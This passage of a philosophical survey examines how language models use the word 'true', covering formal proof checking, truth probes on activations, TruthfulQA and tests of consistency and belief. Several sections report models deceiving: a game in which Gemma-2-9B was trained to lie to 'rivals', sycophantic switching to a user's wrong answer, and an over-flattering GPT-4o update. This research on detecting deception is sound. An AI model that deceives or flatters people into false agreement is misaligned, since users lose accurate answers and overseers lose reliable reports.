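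In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

### When a proof checker decides

A verifiable reward doesn't depend on whether anybody likes the output. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a proof checker or unit test rewards wrong answers, somebody has specified the check badly. But a reward learned from preferences can favour wrong answers even when it matches the preferences perfectly. A proof checker doesn't reward a popular mistake, so training against it could select a model's states for tracking what follows from the axioms.

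A checker can also establish a result that no human community has yet endorsed. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had been working on for decades. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which generalise ordinary space, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. An operator moves the points of such a space around. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved (bounded and linear) operator must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no.

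The release included a version of the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called a kernel can check every step. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"), reported the next day that the machine check had succeeded and that it was now the scientific community's turn. By contrast, mathematicians accepted Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, long before Claude turned it into 13 million lines of Lean in 2026. The conversion took 11 days, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*.

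If agreement among mathematicians made a mathematical statement true, it would not yet have been true on 3 December that the operator has no such subspace. That is hard to believe, and it counts against consensus theories like the one Arai and Tsugawa propose for chatbots. A defender could reply that mathematicians had already agreed on the axioms and rules of proof from which the result follows. But then a statement can be true even if nobody in the community has accepted it or thought of it, which is most of what critics of consensus theories argue for.

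"True" doesn't mean "proved" either. Someone who guessed in 1990 that there was such an operator was right, even without a proof. And by a theorem of Gödel's, if Lean's axioms are consistent, their consistency is a truth that nobody can prove from those axioms alone. A model that had learned to call a statement true only when a checker accepted a proof of it would go wrong in such cases. It would also go wrong if it took a failed proof to show that the theorem was false, since a bad proof of a true theorem earns no reward. Such a model would have learned how to use the word "proved". To use "true" correctly, it would also have to accept that if there is an operator with no such subspace, then it is true that there is one, whether or not anybody ever proves it.

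The checker also depends on human practice for more than its axioms, since people wrote the definitions in Lean's library of mathematics. A kernel can establish that a proof fits a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem mathematicians were interested in. This mattered here because counterexamples already existed for Banach spaces, a wider class of spaces that have lengths but needn't have angles. If the formal statement had been about Banach spaces in general, the kernels would have accepted a proof of something mathematicians already knew. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore unpacked every definition in the statement and confirmed that it is about Hilbert spaces, which required the auditors to know what mathematicians mean by "Hilbert space".

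The auditors also ran the proof through three separate kernels, and all three accepted it. Using three would be pointless if a kernel's acceptance were what made a proof correct. A kernel can have a bug, just as a person who means addition can forget to carry, and programmers who found the bug would correct the kernel, not the rules of logic. The rules come from mathematicians, who can also be wrong about what follows from them. Here, three programs had applied the rules to Claude's operator before most mathematicians had read the proof.

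## What probes of model activations find

If training selects some of a model's internal states for tracking how things are, those states might distinguish true statements from false ones, and the model could use that distinction when it calls a statement true. Researchers look for the distinction with probes, which predict a property from a model's activations, and they have found something like it in many models. It is harder to say what the probes detect, because when statements concern simple, well-known facts, the true ones are also the ones that people repeat, textbooks print and raters reward.

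### Searching without labels

An ordinary probe learns from statements that people have labelled, so it may learn to read whatever the labellers go by. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that needs no labels. It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and relies on the fact that exactly one of each pair is true. The probe p turns the activations for a statement into a number between 0 and 1. If x is a statement and x′ is its opposite, training adjusts the probe to minimise this penalty, averaged over all the pairs:

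[p(x) − (1 − p(x′))]² + [min(p(x), p(x′))]²

The squared difference is zero when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement 0.5, so the minimum term pushes one number in each pair towards zero. A probe that gives the statement about Paris 0.9 and its negation 0.1 has a penalty of 0.01. The penalty rises to 0.25 if the probe gives both 0.5, and to 1.45 if it gives both 0.9.

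The formula has no term for truth. The penalty is 0.01 whether the probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and its negation 0.1, or the reverse. At best, the method sorts statements into two groups, like the final positions in Dummett's board game, and somebody still has to identify which group contains the true ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the two groups needn't be the true and the false, because other properties fit the formula about as well. One such property is being what most Westerners believe. If most of them believe a statement, most will reject its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein had also found in earlier experiments that the method was unreliable when they rephrased sentences with "not". A probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled statements also had trouble with negation. Its accuracy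 on common facts fell from more than 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly".

### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered some of these worries. They studied base models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and first looked for where a model might represent whether a statement is true. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two worked examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran it again with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago" and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time. Copying the activations for the city's name made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", as expected. Copying those around the sentence's full stop had the same effect, which suggests that the model sums up the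 whole statement there.

To find a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark averaged these end-of-sentence activations over true statements and over false ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Directions found from comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", also separated true from false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the two larger models. The wording of the statements doesn't explain this success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier with access only to the words scored 0.49 on the same test, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97.

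The direction doesn't simply mark probable text either. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained another probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text. It did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some sets where the probable ending tends to be false.

The researchers also tested whether the direction affects the model's output. They added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it for true ones. On their scale, 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. This links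 the direction to the model's use of the word "TRUE". But the direction for likely text, which is a poor guide to truth, also scored 0.70 and 0.54. Most of the true Spanish statements are also probable ones, so part of the effect may come from making a statement seem more plausible.

### Why some training sets can't settle what a probe reads

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they therefore can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Collecting more statements of the same kind wouldn't help, as Jayabahu (2026) shows with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and then an "ally" or a "rival" asks for it. To play well, the model must tell the ally the right number and the rival the wrong one.

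Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true number is always the answer that the game prescribes. Training a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same data and labels, and so would produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

Like most probing studies, this one measures success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a truth probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. In this game, the probe has to separate the 1s from the 0s.

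Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma-2-9B until it deceived every rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 at predicting the true number in conversations with rivals. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scores 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 at predicting the prescribed answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true number perfectly from the same activations, although it had about twice as many examples to learn from, and the number was in the prompt, so the model only had to retain it.

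A probe's training data can't settle which of two matching properties the probe reads, just as a speaker's past use can't settle whether "true" means *true* or *trup* if the two agree on every past case. Researchers can rule out a particular rival property by adding cases where it differs from truth. Popular myths would help rule out common belief, provided the model itself rejects them. Ruling out what scientists accept is harder, because researchers need settled answers to use as labels.

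Arithmetic partly avoids this problem, since anyone can work out whether an equation is right even if nobody has written it down before. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", half of which had answers that were wrong by up to ten. When the model was prompted to judge each item, probes trained on these two-step equations also separated true statements about cities from false ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Most such equations have probably never appeared in anyone's writing, so this result is good evidence that the probes detect something other than what people commonly say. It doesn't show how they would classify a popular myth about brains, because a model could work out arithmetic and still rely on common opinion for that topic.

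### Four criteria, and how accurate the probes are

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal state as belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the verdicts that a probe reads from it are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the verdicts fit together across negations, combinations and rephrasings of the same claim.
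- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on it, in the way that suits a belief, when producing its output.

These are criteria for having beliefs, not for understanding the word "true". But people normally call a statement true because they believe it, so a model without anything like beliefs would need some other basis for calling statements true.

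Probes do well on accuracy for simple facts, often separating true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the kind they were trained on. They do less well when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. When Poulis and colleagues used statements about how many of five listed cities are in a certain country, even a probe trained on such statements reached only 0.82. A single direction also captures less of the difference between true and false when a model doesn't know the facts, according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). Neither result counts heavily against the accuracy criterion, which applies only to questions the model should be able to answer.

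### What happens when the sentence contains "not"

The main fault of the early probes was poor coherence, which Poulis and colleagues help to explain. They trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 got nearly everything backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. The probes in the middle layers classified both kinds correctly.

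A probe in an early layer may respond to whether the city and the country belong together, which makes a plain statement true but a negated one false. Poulis and colleagues tracked how this changes across layers by measuring two directions that Lennart Bürger and colleagues had described in 2024. True and false statements swap places along the polarity direction when the sentence contains "not", but stay where they are along the general truth direction. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation connected with truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction.

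This order makes sense because a model has to link Paris with France before it can process how "not" changes the sentence. Critics and defenders of truth probes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by looking at different layers. In the middle layers, the model does well on coherence for simple statements, and probes trained on plain statements also handled pairs of statements joined by "and".

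### Whether one direction serves for every kind of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested uniformity with five kinds of statement:

| Kind | Example from the true or positive group |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
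| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these kinds of example worked well on the others. Frodo never existed, so the sentence about the ring is true only within the story. English speakers would still call it true in a quiz, so the probes' grouping matches how people use the word in that case. The ethical example is in the positive group because it describes decent behaviour, whether or not anyone behaved that way. People would call the behaviour right, but not true. A direction that groups such examples with facts about water may represent something broader than truth, perhaps closer to what English speakers call "right".

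The probes did badly on two kinds of lying, one of which was sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues collected examples of it by asking a model science and mathematics questions, then asking again with a biography of the user, who might claim a doctorate in mathematics and prefer a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie and paired it with a case where the model kept its original answer. Probes trained on other material could barely tell the two apart, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

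For the other kind of lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies. With the labels reversed, a probe that detected literal truth would have scored close to 0, and one that detected compliance with the user's expectation close to 1. The actual score was again about 0.55, which fits neither.

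When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement and lying together, it did well on every one of them. They conclude that models' truth directions range from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of statement. They found the specialised directions by removing the general ones from the activations and training new probes on what remained. But they acknowledge that a probe trained on enough varied examples might find a general direction by adding several specialised ones together, so the general directions may be less unified than they look.

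### Statements that a model knows nothing about

A probe that can only output "true" or "false" must label a statement as one or the other even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this in 16 open models with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false. They then trained a probe with three possible outputs, which found a third signal for statements that were neither. The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, which they would be if they were the two ends of a single scale.

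"Neither" here describes the model's information about a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports it strongly enough, as false if this supports its negation, and as neither if it supports neither the statement nor its negation. A plainly true statement about a real but obscure town could therefore be neither for the model. A competent user of "true" needs to distinguish "I don't know whether that's true" from "that isn't true", and a model with a separate signal for lack of information has at least part of what it needs to do so.

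The third signal could also be a reaction to strange names, since "Staakess" and "Marbate" look odder than the names of most real towns. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that invented names are only a stand-in for missing knowledge, and they suggest more natural examples, such as events after a model's training ended.

### How a conversation moves the direction

Uniformity can also break down within a single conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent information as factual at the beginning and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happens to information the conversation is about, while representations of general knowledge mostly stay the same. These changes may occur because the conversation leads the model to play a particular role.

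A probe's reading can change during a conversation without any change in the model's verdict, because the direction that marks the verdict may have moved. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this movement in four models by calculating the angle between the truth direction for each statement on its own and the direction for the same statement with a relevant passage. The directions were almost at right angles in the early layers and came closer together in the middle layers, though they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

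Even a short instruction can change a model's truth direction, the direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth direction in many layers had little in common with the one for the statements alone.

Training a new probe for each situation doesn't solve the problem. Jayabahu compared differently worded instructions for the game with the ally and the rival. For one wording, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe carried over from another wording scored 0.986. Both had scored perfectly on conversations with allies, and the model and its activations were the same. Researchers therefore need independent evidence before they conclude from a probe that a model's beliefs have changed.

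### Whether models use what the probes read

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use to answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested for this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model statements to label "True" or "False" and told it to answer incorrectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely each one matched the direction of a truth probe, and again by how much the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

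Removing features that ranked highly in both changed the model's answer for up to 27 per cent of the statements. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed it for about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for about 1 per cent. So the model uses part of what the probe reads, but much of the rest makes little difference to its answers.

In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the answers became no more accurate. The shared features seem to favour the word "True" rather than the correct answer. This makes sense because a model that has to answer incorrectly must say "True" of statements it has classed as false.

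Ying and colleagues used factual questions to test whether a smaller Llama model uses their directions. They compared the probability the model gave to the right answer with the probability it gave to a wrong one. Most of the specialised directions improved this ratio, but only by about 5 per cent on average, and the general direction made it about 7 per cent worse. They suggest that the general direction might help people monitor a model even if the model doesn't use it.

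These effects are much smaller than those Marks and Tegmark found. Different models and methods may account for some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. Marks and Tegmark had their model label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", whereas Ying and colleagues had theirs answer a question. A model may rely on a truth direction when it judges a statement but hardly at all when it recalls a name or a date. People can also name Canberra as the capital of Australia without first considering whether that is true.

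Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying the use of the word itself in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had three small models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. A probe had to predict from the activations whether the word fitted the answer. Right and wrong answers each got both words equally often, so the probe could succeed only if the activations reflected how the word and the answer were related.

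The best probes scored between 0.69 and 0.76 on new questions from the collection they were trained on, and between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other collections. So the models' activations indicated, though far from reliably, whether "True" was the right word for an answer. The probes were small neural networks, and they did better than any single direction on most of the tests. The experiment shows that the activations contain this information, but it didn't test whether the models use it.

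### What post-training changes

Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models trained only to predict text, so a model doesn't need raters or automatic checks to develop one. This is what we would expect from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Post-training can still change how the direction relates to a model's output, and Ying and colleagues found signs of this when they compared base models with the chat models built from them.

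Ying and colleagues trained probes on every kind of truth except ethical truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. The probes scored 0.74 in the base Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions for truth and for sycophantic lying were also less similar after post-training, and Qwen models showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

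Another possible explanation for the comparison is that some of the "lies" are not lies. If a user who claims a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with a model about a mathematical question, the model has a reason to reconsider. If post-training made the model give more weight to such claims, it might switch to the user's answer and also classify that answer as true. A truth probe would correctly indicate that the model accepts its new answer, but Ying and colleagues would count this as a failure to detect a lie. In that case, the models would have become more credulous, not better at separating flattery from other falsehoods. Repeating the experiment with users who claim no expertise would help decide between these explanations, since a model would have much less reason to believe them.

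On either explanation, a training signal changed something the model had first learned from text. Post-training altered either how the model represents answers it doesn't accept or which answers it accepts. The evidence comes from a few pairs of models and one way of producing sycophantic answers, so it doesn't show how general the change is.

### From a truth direction to the word "true"

Even a probe that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria would find only what a model takes to be true. Suppose a brain scan shows that Nora doesn't believe people use only 10 per cent of their brains, but she insists that the statement is true because most people believe it. The scan doesn't show what she means by "true". To find that out, we have to look at how her use of the word is connected with her beliefs and with what other people say.

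Experiments that alter activations change when a model outputs "TRUE", which is some evidence that the direction is connected to the model's use of the word. But even if a model called a statement true exactly when the direction marked it as true, it wouldn't follow that "true" meant "marked by this direction". An honest person calls statements true exactly when they believe them, yet "true" doesn't mean "what I believe", because that person can say "I believe the gate was shut, but it may not be true".

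A model's activations don't determine which of its judgments are mistakes. When a probe classifies a popular myth as true based on those activations, researchers count this as an error because they have labelled the myth false. To call it the model's own mistake, they need a standard from outside the activations, such as the function that training gave the model's states or the meaning its words inherited from human speakers.

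A deflationist can also accept that models may have no single truth direction, since following the truth schema doesn't require one. A model could represent facts about gates in one way and facts about numbers in another, and still move correctly between "the gate was shut" and "it is true that the gate was shut". For a deflationist, the most informative experiment would alter a model's activations so that it stops accepting "the gate was shut". If the model has the concept of truth, it should also stop accepting "it is true that the gate was shut", and the same should happen with claims it has only just learned.

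## How models apply "true" in behavioural tests

Researchers can't determine what a model means by "true" from its activations alone, so they also look at how it uses the word. They ask models whether claims are true and compare the answers with what people say, or with other things the same model says and does. The comparison with people is complicated because people don't always agree about when to call an answer true.

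### How people judge a reasonable mistake

In 2022 the philosophers Kevin Reuter and Georg Brun gave people short stories to read. In one, Anne and Robert are on their way to a party, and Anne asks whether any of his friends are there. Robert answers that Jill is, because she told him a few hours ago that she would go. But Jill has changed her plans and isn't there. Participants were asked whether Robert's answer was true or false, or whether they weren't sure. About 60 per cent chose "true", as did about 57 per cent of those who read a similar story about a Rolex. With a hundred people per story, neither figure differs significantly from half.

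Robert was sincere and had good grounds, so he broke only Price's truth norm. If that norm governs how people use "true", most should have answered "false". Reuter and Brun also tried the opposite case, in which Robert forgets that Jill told him she wouldn't go, says that she is at the party, and turns out to be right. About 65 per cent called his answer true, but in the matching Rolex story about 54 per cent called the answer false. Reuter and Brun concluded that "true" might be ambiguous. Some people may use it for claims that match reality, and others for claims that fit the relevant beliefs.

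Mankowitz (2024), in *One “True” Meaning*, argues that the results don't show that "true" has two meanings, because confusion about the task could also produce a nearly even split. Linguists have more direct tests. For example, "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" can make sense if the speaker is pointing at the side of a river, which shows that "bank" has two meanings. Mankowitz applied several such tests to "true" and found no clear evidence that it has more than one meaning. "Robert's answer was true, but it wasn't true" sounds like a contradiction. Some participants may also have been judging Robert, who answered truthfully, rather than what he said.

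The dispute matters to deflationists because the truth schema could capture at most one of the two meanings. It also matters for judging models, because a model that called Robert's answer true would agree with most of the participants but violate the schema, as Jill wasn't at the party. So a poll of first verdicts is a poor standard of correctness. The participants' verdicts after somebody objected "but she wasn't there" would be more informative, but the stories ended before anyone did.

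### Popular falsehoods

Most tests of models use claims on which informed people agree. The best-known, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even if astrologers believe it. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. A model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by never answering, so *TruthfulQA* also records whether each answer is informative.

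The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, but only 21 per cent both truthfully and informatively. A person with internet access scored 94 and 87 per cent. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. On the mirror question, the smallest GPT-3 said something true but useless, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions with the same form but no misconception, so the form of the questions doesn't explain the result. The result is what we would expect if base models reproduce what people write, whether or not it is true. But the questions were also unusually hard for GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues selected more than half of them by testing candidates on its largest version and discarding those it consistently got right.

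Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that larger base models now seem to do better than smaller ones. They also report that chat models do much better than base models with similar scores on tests of general ability, which they attribute to post-training. If so, both training text and later feedback help a model reject popular falsehoods. A model that called a claim true whenever most people believed it, as Nora does, should have kept failing the test.

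However, the scores may partly reflect memorised answers or cues in the answer options. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports finding 47 per cent of TruthfulQA online, so models may have seen many of the questions and their answers in training. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, which made the right one stand out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6 per cent right without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced this version with one that offers a single wrong answer, similar in length and format to the right one where possible. Nearly all models did better on the new version, so they probably hadn't been relying much on the cues in the old one.

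The replacement has a flaw of its own. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and how many negative words they contain. Without seeing the questions, it classified 68.9 per cent of the answers correctly. Negative words helped most, which makes sense because the truth about a myth is often that something doesn't happen. A model that had only learned to prefer denials would seem well informed about myths but go wrong on popular beliefs that are correct. Namjoo and colleagues have released a smaller version with 476 of the 790 answer pairs, on which the six features hardly help.

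All these versions depend on an answer key. Lin and colleagues wrote theirs to roughly the standard of Wikipedia or a scientific article. An outside researcher who checked 100 of the questions disagreed with the key on 7 per cent of them, although Lin and colleagues suspect the checker was wrong about some of these. The key is the judgement of some members of the community who had looked at the evidence, so a model that used "true" to mean "supported by respectable sources" would get the same score as one that used it to mean *true*.

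Questions about past errors could help distinguish a model that uses "true" to mean "supported by respectable sources" from one that uses it as competent speakers do. The first should classify the bad-air theory of cholera as true in the nineteenth century and false now, whereas a competent speaker would say that it was never true.

### Asserting a claim and judging it true

On the deflationist account, a speaker who accepts a claim should also accept that the claim is true. Researchers can test something close to this without an answer key by having a model answer a question and then asking it whether the answer is right.

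Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, apply concepts consistently. In one test, a model had to give an example of a concept and later judge its own example. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.89 for this test and 0.67 for one where the model had to produce something that was not an example. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.67 means that a model's judgement matches its earlier answer about five times in six.

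These figures could overstate or understate how competently models use "true". A model with a habit of saying yes would often agree with itself, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this habit from real consistency. A model that rejects its own answer may have noticed a mistake, in which case a competent speaker would reject the answer too.

The more consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical errors that doctors had identified, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for the models' scores on a medical exam. Much of this link came from one test, which measured whether a model would endorse a correct answer that it had supported with incomplete reasons, so part of the apparent consistency may be leniency. But a deflationist wouldn't expect consistency to make a model reliable, because anyone who follows the schema will call their own claims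 true, including the wrong ones.

Another approach compares the probability a model gives an answer with its confidence that the answer is correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that the two can differ. Asked for a noble gas, a model is much more likely to say "helium" than "oganesson", although both are right. Because "oganesson" is a rare word, the model seldom says it, even when it would judge the answer correct.

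To correct for this, they also ask the model for a wrong answer. They prove that for an ideally consistent speaker,

odds that an answer is correct = r × (probability of giving it when asked for a right answer) / (probability of giving it when asked for a wrong answer).

The factor r accounts for any tendency of the speaker to prefer certain words when giving right answers and others when giving wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues assume it is close to 1. Suppose that, when asked for a noble gas, a model says "helium" with probability 0.3 and "oganesson" with probability 0.001. When asked for something that isn't a noble gas, it says them with probabilities 0.003 and 0.00001. Each answer is 100 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so the model should be about 99 per cent confident that each is correct, even though it gives "helium" 300 times as often as "oganesson" when asked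 for a noble gas.

In one task, Gemma-2-9b-it had to name members of categories. The correlation between the probability it gave an answer and its judgment of that answer was 0.32. Correcting for how common each answer is in general raised this to 0.50. So part of the apparent inconsistency came from confusing what a model often says with what it accepts. Corrections didn't always help, and one made the match worse on a programming task.

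Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to make the two agree, which raised the correlation on the category task to about 0.74 for categories outside the training set. A training signal can therefore produce more of the agreement that deflationists look for. They don't mind where the agreement came from, as long as it extends to new claims.

These tests only roughly approximate a comparison between "the gate was shut" and "it is true that the gate was shut". Judging an answer can take different abilities from finding one, just as many people can follow a proof they could never have discovered. *UQ* (2025) reports that the gap between models' accuracy at answering questions and at judging other models' answers tends to widen as models become more capable, and that the better answerer isn't always the better judge. Some disagreement between a model's answers and its judgements may therefore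 have nothing to do with the word "true".

### Keeping truth apart from belief

A competent speaker also knows that people can believe what is false. In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested whether language models know this, using prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true, but models answered "no" more often when X was false. This could mean that they confuse whether a claim is true with whether someone believes it.

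Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer another explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave the same task to ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 1,000 statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false statements than on true ones with "I believe", and 50 points less accurate with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false statements than on true ones.

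Nguyen and Salim think the models were checking whether X was true instead of answering the question. This would explain the reversal. Someone who doubts a false claim is right to doubt it, so a model checking facts would be inclined to say yes. In a sample of passages from the models' written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether X was true in about 43 per cent. When X was false, these passages led to the right answer only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48 to 81 per cent for four expressions of belief, including "I believe" and "I think". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 per cent.

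So the models seem able to separate belief from truth but often answer the wrong question. The evidence for this is weakened by the fact that the right answer to every question was "yes", so any instruction that made a model more likely to say yes would also have raised its score. Nguyen and Salim guarded against this in another experiment, where they reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to X while it was answering. Its accuracy about beliefs in false claims rose from 59 to 71 per cent, while its accuracy on "Is it true that X?" for false claims fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. But the method worked clearly in only one of the ten models. A simpler check would be to ask questions whose right answer is "no", such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?"

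The allowed answers may also have contributed to the errors. If a friend says "I believe we only use 10 per cent of our brains. Do I believe that?", a helpful reply is "Yes, but it isn't true." The models could answer only "yes", "no" or "undeterminable", so they could not both confirm the belief and correct it. They may have been applying something like Price's truth norm without being asked, whereas the chatbots in Richter and colleagues' study left teachers' myths uncorrected. Whether a model objects to a falsehood seems to depend heavily on what the request appears to call for.

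### Giving way to other speakers

Someone who uses "true" with Price's norm should change a verdict for good reasons, not because others keep insisting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as a discussion in which other AI agents agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

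Agreement among other speakers can be evidence, so a model that adopts their answer is not necessarily just conforming. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 90 per cent sure of the right one, which gives odds of 9 to 1. Three other speakers, each correct 80 per cent of the time, independently choose the wrong answer. Each choice divides the model's odds by 4, because such a speaker is four times as likely to choose an answer when it is right as when it is wrong. The odds fall to 9/64, so the model should now be only about 12 per cent confident in its original answer and should change its mind. If a single speaker gives the wrong answer three times, the odds should fall only once, to 9/4, and the model should stay about 69 per cent confident.

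When several agents in its prompt agree, a model can't easily tell which of these situations it is in, because copies of the same agent would all make the same mistake. So the drop to 33.8 per cent shows that correct answers were easy to change, but not how often changing them was unreasonable. To find out, researchers would have to compare the effect of new witnesses with that of one user repeating the same objection.

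Xu and colleagues also asked the model about facts related to each one they tested, such as other events in the same person's career. The model kept its correct answer more often when it also answered the related questions correctly. In one test with Qwen3-30B, adding more agents that gave the wrong answer lowered accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent for these well-connected facts, and from 76 to 60 per cent for poorly connected ones.

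Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found a similar result in 12 models. They used a probe to estimate which statements a model believes and which it has not rejected. A belief's stability is the proportion of the unrejected statements that the model can take as given and still hold the belief. For example, a model may be equally sure that Oslo is in Norway and that Paris is in France, but its belief about Oslo is less stable if it hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs held with equal confidence, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

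We would expect this of a speaker who responds to reasons, because someone who knows a lot about a subject has more grounds for rejecting a false objection. But a model could also be more stubborn about subjects that appear often in its training text, and it would know more related facts about them too. Dies and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way because they compared equally strong beliefs, although their measure depends on what their probes detect.

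### Moore's paradox

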